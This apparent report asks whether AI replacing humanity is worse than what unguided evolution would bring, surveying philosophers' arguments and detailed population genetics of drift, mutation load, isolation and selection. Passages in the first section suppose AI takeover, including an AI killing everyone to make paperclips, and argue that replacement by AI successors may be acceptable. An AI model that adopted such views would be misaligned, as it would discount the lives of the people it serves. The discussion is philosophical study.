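# Long-run human evolution as a baseline for judging change driven by AI

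## The argument from evolution and the terms it needs

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Three million years ago, its ancestors were upright-walking apes with brains roughly a third the size of a modern human's. Evolution did not stop when *Homo sapiens* appeared, and if humans go on having children for another few million years, their descendants may differ from people today as much as people today differ from those apes. Humans would go on evolving even if nobody ever built an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system.

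One worry about advanced AI is that it will change humanity beyond recognition or replace it. Some writers reply that if evolution would eventually do the same, this prospect is less distinctively bad than it seems, and the present kind of human being has no special claim to be preserved. In this report, the *evolutionary baseline* is the course humanity would take through biological evolution if advanced AI did not change or replace it, and the *baseline argument* is the reasoning that rests on it. The argument has several versions. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, treats AI systems as descendants of humanity much like any others.

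### How a species changes

Evolution is change in the inherited makeup of a population from one generation to the next. A generation is the average age gap between parents and their children, which in humans is 25 to 30 years, so *Homo sapiens* has existed for only 10,000 to 12,000 generations. Children inherit their parents' genes with occasional copying errors, or mutations, so people carry slightly different variants of the same genes. An individual keeps nearly the same genes for life, but variants become more or less common in the population over time.

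Natural selection is one cause of such change. Some variants make their carriers slightly more likely to survive and have children, so more copies of those variants reach the next generation and they become more common. This requires no intention, and small advantages add up over many generations. If a variant leaves 1 per cent more copies per generation than the alternatives and starts as one copy in a thousand, it will make up half of all copies after about 700 generations, or roughly 20,000 years. Variants also become more or less common by chance, which biologists call genetic drift.

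*Unguided evolution* is evolution that nobody steers on purpose. *Steered evolution* is evolution whose direction people choose, for instance by editing the genes of embryos. Humans might do some steering even without advanced AI, but the simplest form of the baseline argument starts from unguided evolution.

Textbooks usually define a species as a group of organisms that can breed with one another and have fertile offspring. This definition works well enough for animals alive at the same time but badly for ancestors and descendants, since nobody can test whether a person today could have children with someone who lived a million years ago. Biologists who study a single line of descent therefore draw the boundary between species according to how much the bodies differ. Every child belongs to the same species as its parents, but after enough generations the descendants belong to a different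 species from their distant ancestors. The philosopher Torres (2015) writes in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that evolution has "no final forms, only transitional ones."

A species can end in two ways. Its last members can die without offspring, as the last dodo did, or its descendants can evolve until biologists would class them as a different species. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a paper on how much it is worth spending to prevent human extinction, puts the typical lifespan of a mammal species at one to two million years.

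The debate about AI depends on a related distinction between transformation and replacement. In a *transformation*, people or their children gradually become something different. In a *replacement*, other beings take humanity's place and humans die out or become marginal. A *successor* is any being that takes humanity's place, whether or not it descends from humans biologically. Slow change in the human body over a million years is plainly transformation, and machines that keep running after the last human has died are plainly a replacement. Other cases are mixed. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, describes a future in which genetic engineering yields a new species of "posthumans" within one or two generations, after which the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* die out. This is a very fast transformation for families whose children become posthuman, and a replacement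 for everybody else.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the baseline argument runs as follows.

1. Unguided evolution would change humanity beyond recognition.
2. That would be no catastrophe.
3. AI-driven change does not differ from it in any way that matters.
4. So AI-driven change is no catastrophe either, or at least not a distinctive one.

Step 1 is a claim about biology, so evidence about past and present human evolution bears on it directly. The phrase "beyond recognition" may refer only to bodies, or also to minds and what people care about. The argument is much more ambitious if it refers to all three.

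The idea that such change would be no catastrophe is appealing mostly because, if all of humanity gradually changed into something else, it would be hard to point to anyone for whom things went badly. A taxonomist would have to record the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, but nobody would die any sooner because of the change. Each generation would raise children much like itself, and nobody would live through a moment at which humanity ended. Those who find this scenario harmless can add that people already alter themselves with organ transplants, contraceptive implants and laser eye surgery, and live in surroundings very different from those of their ancestors.

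In the 2015 essay, Torres imagines a happier outcome, in which natural selection turns humanity over millions of years into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, that is more intelligent, wiser, fitter and more altruistic than people have ever been. Many writers use "existential risk" for anything that threatens the survival of the human species. On that definition, the arrival of *Gedanken experimentus* would be an existential catastrophe because *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, yet the outcome looks desirable. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction. The example is hypothetical, and Torres assumes the improvement from the start. It gives good reason to think that a species can disappear without disaster, but no reason to expect that unguided evolution would lead to such a good outcome.

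Steps 2 and 3 also appear together in academic philosophy. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks how to define the kind of disaster that people who study threats to humanity's future are trying to prevent. She argues that the death of the human species cannot be the whole answer, because if *Homo sapiens* evolved so far that its descendants counted as a distinct species, that alone would be no cause for concern. She adds that another type of entity becoming dominant on Earth need not be a catastrophe either from an impartial point of view, meaning one that gives humans no extra weight for being one's own kind. She applies this both to entities humans create, such as AI, and to those that arise by mutation in a competing species.

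Greaves's condition is that the new dominant species must have the properties that made humans morally special, which she takes to be intelligence and sentience, the capacity for well-being. She loosens this condition in a footnote, writing that it matters more fundamentally that large numbers of beings with high welfare exist throughout the long future. On this view, a takeover by AI without sentience might be acceptable if that AI went on to create such beings. Greaves applies the same standard to evolved and artificial successors, and her reasoning does not depend on evolution as a precedent. Anyone who accepts the standard has a reason to accept step 3.

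Without some such standard, a defender of step 3 has to take the apparent differences one at a time and argue that each either is not real or does not matter. AI could change the world within decades, whereas evolution takes hundreds of thousands of years. Replacement might involve killing. AI systems are not anyone's biological children, and the people who build them make choices that nobody makes in unguided evolution.

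The conclusion in step 4 has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that AI-driven change is not a catastrophe at all, which requires all three premises. The weak reading is that it might be a catastrophe, but no worse than what evolution would have led to anyway. This claim does not require step 2, so someone who thinks that evolution would ruin humanity, and that AI would ruin it in much the same way, can accept the weak reading.

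### Why the comparison is with a baseline

Both readings assume that how bad an event is depends on what would have happened without it. In *A good exit*, a paper on how the human species should end, Handfield applies this idea to extinction. He suggests that a death harms someone only if it is worse than some other way that person might have lived and then died, and that something similar holds for a species. A species cannot live forever, because the stars will eventually go out and leave too little energy for living things, so the alternative to extinction soon is extinction later.

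The baseline argument has the same structure, with slow transformation in place of later extinction. Let A be the value of a future in which AI changes or replaces humanity, E the value of the future along the evolutionary baseline, and P the value of a future in which people stay as they are now. Someone who assumes that people would stay as they are without AI will put the loss at P − A. A defender of the baseline argument replies that this future was never available, so the loss is only E − A. If step 3 is right, E and A are about equal and the loss is close to zero.

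### Two conclusions

People draw two different conclusions from this reasoning. One is that replacement by AI is less bad than it seems. The other is that nobody should value the present *human form*, the typical body and mind of present-day *Homo sapiens*, because it is a passing stage in a long process. These conclusions are easy to confuse. In the 2023 article, Torres attributes to Google co-founder Larry Page the view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution". Calling digital life "natural" places it in a sequence in which humans are one stage, and calling it "desirable" adds the judgment that this next step is good.

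The conclusion about the human form can be true while the conclusion about replacement is false. Perhaps there is no reason to care whether people have five fingers on each hand, sleep eight hours a night or feel jealousy quite as they do now. But if machines killed everyone next year, billions of people would still lose their lives and everything they had hoped to do.

Torres also has a case of this kind, the Problem of Bad Extinction. Engineers upload the conscious mind of a religious extremist to a computer, where it copies itself many times. The copies share the extremist's beliefs and make themselves vastly more intelligent than any human. They destroy humanity, then settle the cosmos and prosper. Someone who places no value on the human form can still be appalled by this.

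An ambiguity in the word "humanity" helps to explain how the two conclusions can differ. Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that the word can mean the members of the species or something more. She imagines a virus that spreads over the Earth and takes away people's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but without complex language, art, music or science, and many people would say that humanity has not survived. If they are right, wanting humanity to have a future is different from wanting the species to continue. She also considers defining humanity as human achievements, abilities and flourishing, and notes that humanity in this sense could continue without any humans.

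Someone who values humanity only because people can reason, make art and care about one another places no value on the human form for its own sake. That person would still regard replacement by machines that could do none of these things as the loss of everything that mattered. The argument that replacement is harmless because the human form has no value in itself therefore works only if replacement would destroy nothing else of value.

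The opposite combination is also possible. A person might love the human form as others love a dying language, but believe that evolution will eliminate it anyway, and so think replacement by AI is a smaller loss than it first appears.

Not everyone who defends replacement relies on evolution. Torres reports that the philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that people have a strong moral reason to provide a much better world for future generations if they would sacrifice comparatively little, and that one way to do so may be to replace the human species with artificial creatures that have better lives. Shiller thinks replacement could be an improvement, while the baseline argument shows at most that it would be no worse than what evolution would have brought anyway.

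### Terminal, final and normative extinction

"Extinction" is as ambiguous as "humanity". Of at least six kinds of human extinction that Torres recognises, three matter here:

- *Terminal extinction*: *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever.
- *Final extinction*: *Homo sapiens* disappears and leaves no successor.
- *Normative extinction*: humanity has successors, but they lack something that successors ought to have.

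Final extinction always includes terminal extinction. It cannot occur together with normative extinction, which requires a successor. If "disappears" covers the case in which a species evolves into another, the terms apply like this:

| Course of events | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disease kills everyone and nothing takes humanity's place | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Homo sapiens* slowly evolves into another species | Yes | No | Only if the descendants lack something essential |
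| Engineered posthumans appear and the remaining humans die out | Yes | No | Only if the posthumans lack something essential |
| Machines without consciousness outlast humans | Yes | No | Yes, if value requires consciousness |
| An AI kills everyone in order to make paperclips | Yes | No | Yes |

Torres argues that many influential people who warn that AI could cause human extinction have only final and normative extinction in mind, and that some of them would welcome terminal extinction if the right successors took over. The support for this is a set of quotations from several well-known writers and technologists, which is weak evidence about a whole movement. Torres's terms are useful whether or not the accusation is fair.

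A defender of the baseline argument accepts that terminal extinction will happen either way but denies that it is a catastrophe. Both evolution and AI would leave successors, so neither would bring final extinction. Most of the disagreement is then about normative extinction. People who agree on every fact about a successor can still reach different verdicts because they disagree about what it ought to have. Greaves looks for intelligence and sentience. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, gives a longer list of what is special about humanity, including complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, the ability to make and appreciate art, and a sense of history. A species of clever, contented beings with no music and no interest in their own past would meet Greaves's condition but fall short on Frick's list.

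## How drift, mutation and isolation change a population

Step 1 of the baseline argument is that unguided evolution would change humanity beyond recognition. Natural selection is one mechanism for this change, and chance is another. Geneticists can calculate fairly well how fast chance changes a population, because the speed depends mainly on the population's size, its mutation rate and whether groups within it live apart.

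### Drift

Everyone has two copies of most genes and passes one of them, at random, to each child. A parent of two who carries one copy of a rare variant has a one-in-four chance of passing it to both children and the same chance of passing it to neither. In a village, a few such accidents can make a variant common or eliminate it, but in a population of millions they nearly cancel out.

The standard model of genetic drift treats N people as a pool of 2N gene copies and fills the next generation with 2N random draws from that pool. Some copies may be drawn several times and others not at all. If a variant makes up a share p of the pool, its expected share in the next generation is still p, but its actual share varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/(2N). For a variant at 50 per cent, the typical change in one generation is 11 percentage points among ten people and about a third of a point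 among 10,000. *Structural Drift* explains that the share keeps wandering until it reaches 0 or 100 per cent, then stays there unless mutation brings the lost variant back.

Drift therefore reduces variation. Two gene copies picked at random from the new generation have a 1/(2N) chance of descending from the same copy in the parents' generation, which makes them identical. Otherwise, they are as likely to differ as two random copies in the parents' generation were. So the probability that two random copies differ shrinks by a fraction 1/(2N) every generation.

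Most new variants disappear within a few generations. In a population of N people, a new neutral variant, one that doesn't affect survival or reproduction, has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually spreading to everyone. The geneticists Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta calculated how long this takes when it happens. A variant that starts at share p needs on average −4N(1 − p) ln(1 − p)/p generations, which is about 4N for a single new copy. If a generation lasts 28 years, that is 40,000 generations, or 1.1 million years, in a population of 10,000. In a population of 8 billion, it is about 900 billion years, or 65 times the age of the universe.

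The N in these formulas is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. It can be far below the head count because some people have many children and others none, and because population crashes have a lasting effect. A population that numbers a million for nine generations and a thousand for one drifts like a steady population of about 9,900. Selection lowers the effective size too, because a neutral variant rises or falls along with its neighbours on the chromosome. Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, simulated a population of 20,000 with this effect included and found an effective size of about 7,500, close to what geneticists infer for ancestral humans. For people today, the geneticist Michael Lynch, in *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism*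 (2016), estimates the effective size at about a billion.

| Effective size | Time for drift to remove half of the variation | Average time for a new neutral variant to spread to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,900 years | 11,200 years |
| 1,000 | 39,000 years | 112,000 years |
| 10,000 | 390,000 years | 1.1 million years |
| 1 billion | 39 billion years | 112 billion years |
| 8 billion | 310 billion years | 900 billion years |

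These figures assume a constant population size and, for the middle column, no new mutations. Suppose, for example, that the inherited part of height has a standard deviation of 6 centimetres and that selection doesn't act on height. In a population of effective size N, drift then changes the average by roughly 6/√N centimetres a generation. The direction is random, so the steps partly cancel and the total change grows with the square root of the number of generations. Over a million years, average height would typically change by about 11 centimetres in a population with an effective size of 10,000, and by about a tenth of a millimetre in one with an effective size of 8 billion.

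Humanity's ancestors lived in small populations for most of the past three million years, so chance influenced their evolution much more than it influences ours now. Projections based on the past rate of change have to allow for this.

### Mutation and genetic distance

Geneticists measure the mutation rate by sequencing the DNA of two parents and their child and counting the changes that appear only in the child. Lynch collects estimates of 1.1 to 1.7 changes per 100 million sites (letters of DNA) per generation. At a rate of 1.2 per 100 million, a child has about 70 new changes among 6 billion letters. Lynch's total is about 100, which takes into account other kinds of mutation and the higher estimates.

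A million years is about 36,000 generations. At 1.2 mutations per 100 million sites per generation, a line of descent from one person to a distant descendant would change at about 0.04 per cent of sites in that time, or 0.06 per cent at the top of Lynch's range. This rate does not depend on population size, because a population of N people produces new neutral mutations in proportion to 2N, and each has a 1/(2N) chance of spreading to everyone. In a very large population, the changes still accumulate as differences between people, but they take far longer to spread to everyone.

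Counting single-letter changes only, two living people differ at about 0.1 per cent of sites, and a human and a chimpanzee at about 1.2 per cent. A million years of mutation along one line would add less than half the difference between two living people. If the human and chimpanzee lineages had each built up half of the 1.2 per cent at today's human rate, they would have split 14 million years ago, about twice as long ago as fossils suggest. Part of this discrepancy arises because the common ancestors already differed from one another before the split, and earlier apes probably had shorter generations.

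Genetic distance is a poor measure of how much a creature has changed, so a million years would not necessarily take humanity one thirtieth of the way to something as different as a chimpanzee. Lynch estimates that 1 to 10 per cent of mutations affect survival or reproduction, so at least nine tenths of the distance is no guide to changes in the body or mind. The effects of the rest vary enormously. One changed letter in the FGFR3 gene causes the most common form of dwarfism, while two people of similar build and temperament may differ at 3 million sites. For the baseline argument, the percentages are useful mainly as a measure of elapsed time.

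### Harmful mutations when selection weakens

Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, and selection normally keeps them rare. Muller (1950), in *Our load of mutations*, compared them to a firm's delivery trucks. If the firm buys two a year and each lasts three years, it will always own six. Similarly, if mutation creates a harmful variant at rate u, and each copy reduces its carrier's expected number of children by a fraction s, the variant's frequency settles at about u/s. Milder variants persist longer and affect more people before they disappear. Muller therefore argued that each new harmful mutation, however mild, eventually causes about one death or failure to reproduce.

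Muller thought that medicine and comfort had weakened selection and that radiation was adding mutations. He estimated that the average person carried eight harmful mutations and that the 2.3 children of a typical Western couple were the survivors of about three conceptions. If this genetic load doubled, the share of conceptions that survived would fall from about 0.8 to 0.6, leaving 1.8 children per couple, too few to replace their parents. To prevent this, he wanted society to control who had children. *Caution, Overload* (Teicher, 2018) describes the troubled past of the idea of genetic load.

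Lynch revived the worry with modern data. If treatment cut the harm of a mild variant from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the variant would eventually become ten times as common, but half of the rise would take about 700 generations, or nearly 20,000 years. With no selection at all, fitness (expected success in surviving and having children) would start to fall at once. Lynch estimates the loss at about 1 per cent per generation by multiplying about 100 new mutations per person by the 1 per cent that are harmful and by an average harm of 1 per cent each. A less cautious calculation gives 5 per cent. He expects noticeable effects in rich societies within about a century, and is particularly worried about the brain because thousands of genes affect how it works.

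The best direct test in a mammal came later and points to a slower decline. Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024), in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, bred 55 lines of mice by brother-sister mating for 21 generations. In such tiny families, whether a mutation survives depends mostly on chance, with little influence from selection. The researchers also froze embryos near the start and later raised them as controls. Litter size rose by 13.5 per cent over the experiment, evidently for environmental reasons, so without the controls mutation would have looked beneficial. The mutated mice had litters 3.6 per cent smaller than the controls, a loss of about 0.2 per cent a generation, with a margin of error that includes zero.

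Mice mutate about half as fast as humans per generation, so a crude conversion gives a loss of 0.4 per cent a generation for people. From an earlier experiment on mice with defective DNA repair, Lynch estimated 0.5 per cent, half his headline figure of 1 per cent. Over a thousand years, a steady loss of 0.4 per cent a generation compounds to 13 per cent, compared with 30 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent and 84 per cent at 5 per cent. Chebib and colleagues conclude that the loss should not concern people in the foreseeable future.

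Calculations of mutation load have also gone badly wrong before. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* describes a classic paradox. If each person has 2.2 new harmful mutations that act independently, average fitness should be e^−2.2, or about 0.11 of the fitness of someone with no harmful mutations. If the shortfall took the form of early deaths, each woman would need about 18 children to keep the population stable. Women have never averaged close to that many, yet the population has not died out. One explanation is that people mostly compete with one another, not with someone who has no harmful mutations. For example, if a valley has fewer winter dens than bears, timid bears lose out, but if there are enough dens for all, timidity does them no harm.

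Another objection is that whether a mutation is harmful depends on the environment. Type 1 diabetes once meant death in childhood, but with insulin, people with gene variants that raise its risk may have as many children as anyone else. Calling an increase in these variants a decline in fitness means measuring fitness in an environment people no longer live in. Lynch replies that cancer and psychiatric illness do harm whatever genes other people have. That is fair, but his 1 per cent does not measure suffering or the cost of treatment. According to Chebib and colleagues, fitness would actually fall when conditions worsen and selection returns, because a population that has come to rely on medicine would then suffer the effects of all the mutations it has accumulated.

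Selection also continues. Many embryos with serious mutations miscarry, and medicine has done little to change that. According to *Relaxed selection and mutation accumulation are best studied empirically*, most writing on the subject consists of editorials with rough calculations that leave out selection before birth.

Muller also feared a rise in the mutation rate, which older fatherhood is now pushing up. Matheson and colleagues address this part of his fear. They estimate that each person has 2 to 10 new harmful mutations. In their simulation of 200,000 generations, 56,255 slightly harmful mutations spread through the whole population, but 6,387 beneficial ones with much larger effects made up for them. With 10 per cent more mutations of both kinds, the simulated population took 127 generations to raise its fitness by a tenth, instead of 151. The result depends on the assumed supply of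 beneficial mutations, which nobody has measured well. It answers the worry about older fathers well, but it answers Lynch's worry about medicine poorly because selection in the simulation never weakens.

The evolutionary baseline covers a period much longer than the foreseeable future. Even at 0.4 per cent a generation, 10,000 years without any selection would remove about three quarters of fitness. Such a decline could hardly continue. Either the damage would become too severe for medicine to offset and selection would return, or people would learn to correct mutations on purpose, which is steered evolution. Until then, people would become sicker and more dependent on treatment, which is far from the gentle transformation that makes step 2 of the baseline argument appealing.

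### Isolation

The slow figures for drift all assume that humanity remains a single interbreeding population. A group that leaves to found a separate settlement takes only a sample of the original variation. A hundred founders carry 200 copies of each gene, so a variant that makes up 1 per cent of copies on Earth has a 13 per cent chance of being absent from the settlement. The speed of drift then depends on the settlement's own size. At an effective size of 100, the settlement loses about two thirds of its variation in 6,000 years, and at 1,000 it loses about a tenth.

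Separate species form when two such groups can no longer have fertile children together. Suppose the ancestors of both groups had versions A and B of two genes that work together. A new version of A spreads in one group, and a new version of B spreads in the other. Each new version works well with the old version of the other gene, but the two new versions have never occurred together, and a child who inherits both may be sterile or die. *Mating system and speciation I*, a study of how such clashes build up, gives the average time for a neutral variant of this kind to arise and spread as 1/(2μ) + 4N generations, where μ is the mutation rate for these variants. The first term is the wait for the right mutation, and the second is the time the variant takes to spread. Only the second is shorter in a small group. At the rates the study simulates, the wait for one pair of genes ranges from 20,000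 to 2 million generations, or 560,000 to 56 million human years. The first clash would come much sooner if many pairs of genes could clash, but nobody knows how many such pairs humans have.

Evidence from humans and reindeer also suggests that isolated populations become separate species slowly. Peoples of the Americas and of Eurasia lived apart for well over 10,000 years and had fertile children when they met again. The ancestors of modern humans and of Neanderthals probably separated more than 500,000 years ago, yet the two later interbred, and most people outside Africa still carry about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. Reindeer on the Arctic islands of Svalbard are an example of a very small isolated population. Simulations in *Adaptation to the High-Arctic island environment despite long-term reduced genetic variation* fit the animals' genomes best with 25 to 50 founders and a later population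 of 1,000 to 2,000. Inbreeding probably changed their load of harmful variants within 200 to 1,000 years. Although these reindeer have been isolated for millennia, biologists still class them as a subspecies rather than a separate species.

Some biologists expect humans to evolve much faster in space settlements. In Nautilus' *The Martians Are Coming—and They’re Human*, the biologist Scott Solomon suggests that a ship of 100 colonists might give rise to a new type of human on Mars in a few hundred generations, perhaps in as little as 6,000 years. He gives no calculation. Chance alone could not do it, since even at an effective size of 100 a new neutral variant takes about 11,200 years on average to spread to everyone. In the earlier example of height, the average in a population of that size would typically drift by about 7 centimetres in 6,000 years, which is less than the gap between the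 tallest and shortest nations today. Solomon's estimate has to rest on strong selection by low gravity and radiation, and on radiation raising the mutation rate, which would shorten the wait for incompatible variants.

Solomon's ideal colony would have around 100,000 people from all over the world, to preserve genetic diversity, according to ZME Science. That size would help keep the settlers healthy, but it would also slow their divergence by chance. At an effective size of 100,000, a neutral variant would take an average of 11 million years to spread through the population. According to the MIT Press Reader's *Will Life on Mars Require a Genetic Rewrite?*, natural change on Mars would probably be relatively slow and unpleasant for the people going through it. The article gives this as a reason to consider genetic engineering.

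Isolation would also have to be nearly complete. As a rule of thumb, one migrant per generation who settles and has children is enough to stop two populations from drifting far apart. This holds for populations of any size, because a single migrant makes up a smaller share of a large population, but drift is also weaker there. A Mars settlement that receives regular ships from Earth would hardly be isolated. Solomon's best reason to expect contact to stop is disease. Visitors might be dangerous to settlers who grow up without Earth's microbes, and Astronomy's *Colonizing Mars could speed up human evolution* reports his suggestion that new diseases on either planet could lead to travel bans. Settlements around other stars would be isolated by distance, since the journey might take longer than a lifetime.

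As long as people remain one large, interbreeding population, chance can do almost nothing to make humanity unrecognisable in a million years, so a defender of step 1 has to rely on selection or isolation. Under isolation, a few thousand settlers would diverge while the billions on Earth stayed much as they were, and the evolutionary baseline would include several kinds of human descendant living at the same time.

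## How selection changes humans over centuries and over a million years

Geneticists can measure how fast selection changes people over a few generations, and palaeontologists can see how much change remains after millions of years. The short-term rates are often hundreds of times higher than the long-term ones, so a projection of the human future depends heavily on which rate we use.

### The breeder's equation

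Animal and plant breeders predict the effect of one generation of selection with the formula R = h²S. R, the *response*, is the change in a trait's average from the parents' generation to their children's. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on, so it lies between 0 and 1. S, the *selection differential*, is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average across their whole generation.

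Multiplying by h² removes the part of the parents' difference from the population average that their children do not inherit. Tall people, for example, are tall partly because of their genes and partly because they ate well and avoided serious illness as children, and they pass on only the genes.

Suppose that height has a heritability of 0.4 and that S is 0.05 standard deviations. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so the average father would be 3.5 millimetres taller than the average man. This would happen if men had 5 per cent more children for every extra 7 centimetres of height. The response is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 standard deviations, or 1.4 millimetres, per generation. That is too little to notice within a lifetime, but after 50 generations, or about 1,400 years, the average would have risen by one standard deviation, and the average man would be taller than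 84 per cent of men today.

The formula is exact only under simplifying assumptions, and it covers only one generation. Using it for 50 generations requires assuming that S and h² stay constant. Heritability can change without any change in the genes. For example, if every child in a poor country ate well, differences in diet would stop causing differences in height, and the heritability of height would rise. The selection differential can change even more easily, because it depends on who happens to have more children.

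### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Ancient DNA can show what selection has done over a longer period. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years and 6,438 living people. About 10,000 of the ancient genomes were new.

Migration makes this kind of work difficult. If farmers with a certain variant move into a region of hunter-gatherers, the variant becomes more common there even if it doesn't help its carriers. The researchers therefore used each person's genetic similarity to everyone else to predict how common a variant should be, then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. A variant that becomes steadily more common across times and places, by more than ancestry can explain, is probably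 under *directional selection*, which pushes a trait or gene variant consistently in one direction.

They found 479 separate places in the genome where the probability of directional selection was above 99 per cent. Earlier scans of ancient DNA had found between 12 and 21. The typical advantage or disadvantage was a little under 1 per cent per generation, but some were much larger. A variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost none to about 20 per cent of gene copies in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected people against some infection. The variant for blood type B rose from about 0 to 10 per cent in 6,000 years.

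Even so, directional selection accounts for only about 2 per cent of the change in variant frequencies. Migration, genetic drift and selection that kept changing direction account for nearly all the rest. The two results are compatible because frequencies changed so much over this period that even 2 per cent of the change reflects selection on thousands of variants.

Most traits depend on many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. A *polygenic score* adds up a person's variants, weighting each by its estimated effect on the trait in people alive today. Akbari and colleagues calculated how far average scores had shifted, after allowing for ancestry.

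| Score built to predict | Shift over 10,000 years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |

A shift of one standard deviation in 10,000 years is about 0.003 standard deviations per generation, a seventh of the rate in the height example. That is still fast by evolutionary standards, and a defender of step 1 can fairly cite it as evidence that humans kept evolving after the invention of farming.

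The effect of these shifts on people is much less clear. Household income in the modern sense and intelligence tests did not exist in the Bronze Age. The variants that raise the scores for schooling, income and intelligence also overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection on diet and metabolism might have shifted all of these scores. The signal for schooling seems real, since it reappeared when the researchers used variant effects estimated in East Asians and, more weakly, effects estimated within families. But this does not show which of the variants' effects mattered at the time. Akbari and colleagues found no such signal for brain volume, and an apparent trend in height disappeared once they corrected for ancestry.

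A score also reflects only part of the inherited variation in a trait. If a score explains 10 per cent of the variation in a trait, a shift of one standard deviation in the score predicts a shift of only about 0.3 standard deviations in the trait. Variants missing from the score may also have changed in frequency, so the true genetic change could be larger or smaller. All of this evidence comes from one region, during a period when its inhabitants took up farming, built towns and began living close to their livestock.

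Some of the clearest changes also reversed. One variant makes people with two copies very likely to fall ill with tuberculosis. Its frequency rose from about 0 to 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3 per cent, perhaps because tuberculosis became more common. Variants that raise the risk of multiple sclerosis and of iron overload also rose and then stopped rising or declined. The scores for schooling, income and intelligence shifted mostly before about 2,000 years ago.

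Akbari and colleagues conclude that selection on particular variants must have changed over time, because human populations differ much less than they would if selection had kept its direction. At a steady advantage of 0.86 per cent, the median in their study, a variant carried on 13 per cent of gene copies would reach 99 per cent in about 750 generations, or 21,000 years. Populations have lived apart in different environments for longer than that, yet only a handful of variants are carried by nearly everyone in one part of the world and hardly anyone in another. Akbari and colleagues also suggest that selection may have become stronger as people took up farming and began to live closer together. If rapid changes in lifestyle intensify selection, the next few thousand years could bring a lot of it, though not necessarily in a consistent direction.

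### Selection in living populations

Selection continues in rich countries, mostly through differences in how many children people have, since nearly all children now survive to adulthood. In *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population* (2010), Sean Byars and colleagues studied women in the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. They measured which traits were associated with having more children, estimated how heritable those traits were, and used an extended breeder's equation to predict how the traits would change. According to *Time*, if nothing else changed, the average woman ten generations later would be 2 centimetres shorter and 1 kilogram heavier, with a healthier heart. She would have her first child five months earlier and reach menopause ten months later.

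The predicted fall in height is 2 millimetres per generation, or about 0.03 standard deviations, which is slightly faster than in the worked example. But Douglas Ewbank, the demographer who did the statistical analysis, warned that cultural change could wipe out the predicted effects. For example, the biologist Jerry Coyne notes in *Are we still evolving?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010) that the average height of Japanese people has risen by more than 11 centimetres since 1900 because of better food and medical care. That rise is more than five times the fall predicted for Framingham over ten generations.

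Culture can also outweigh selection on the timing of births. In a historical Canadian population with large families and stable living conditions, the age at which women had their first child fell by about three years over 140 years, which *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes as a response to natural selection. Selection in modern Europe and the United States also favours early first births, yet women there had their first children later and later in the second half of the twentieth century, as *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* notes. The genetic tendency may well have shifted slightly towards earlier births while behaviour moved the other way.

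Larger studies now look for selection on polygenic scores. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) calculated scores for 33 traits in 409,629 British people of European ancestry and tested whether people with higher scores had more or fewer children than others born in the same year. Children's scores are on average midway between their parents' scores, so the slope of this relationship predicts how far the average score will move in the next generation. After the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the British population, 23 of the 33 slopes were clearly different from zero. People whose scores predicted more education, higher earnings and better health tended to have fewer children. Beauchamp (2016) and Kong and colleagues (2017) had also found weak selection against variants linked to more schooling.

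Several of the British scores shifted by about 0.05 standard deviations between people born 30 years apart. Some of this may be due to emigration or to who volunteered for the study. If the whole shift were due to selection and continued at the same rate for 10,000 years, it would total about 17 standard deviations. The shifts measured in ancient genomes over 10,000 years were mostly around one standard deviation, and the long-term trend for schooling ran in the opposite direction to the recent British one.

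The British results also suggest why such trends might not last. Higher wages make children easier to afford, but they also mean that parents lose more income when they take time off work. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui argue that this loss matters more to people on low incomes, while for richer people the two effects roughly balance. Consistent with this, selection was much stronger among people with low incomes and little education, and many slopes reversed among women who had their first child at 22 or later. Better childcare, longer parental leave or a different kind of labour market could therefore weaken or reverse the selection without any change in biology.

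The 2025 review *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* reports that, according to English wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, the wealthiest men left nearly twice as many children as the poorest. With industrialisation, people with higher incomes in much of the world went from having more children than people with lower incomes to having fewer.

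Selection can also act in opposite directions on men and women. In developed countries it usually favours shorter women and taller men, according to *Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently of socioeconomic background*. Because men and women share nearly all their genes and inherit them from both parents, much of the change cancels out.

Selection on the wish for children itself might be more persistent, since a change in the labour market would not obviously end it.

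### Why short-term rates do not continue

At 0.02 standard deviations per generation, a million years of selection would change a trait by about 700 standard deviations. For men's height, that would make the average man 50 metres taller. The Framingham trend gives an equally absurd result. If women's average height kept falling by 2 millimetres per generation, it would go from 1.6 metres to zero in about 22,000 years.

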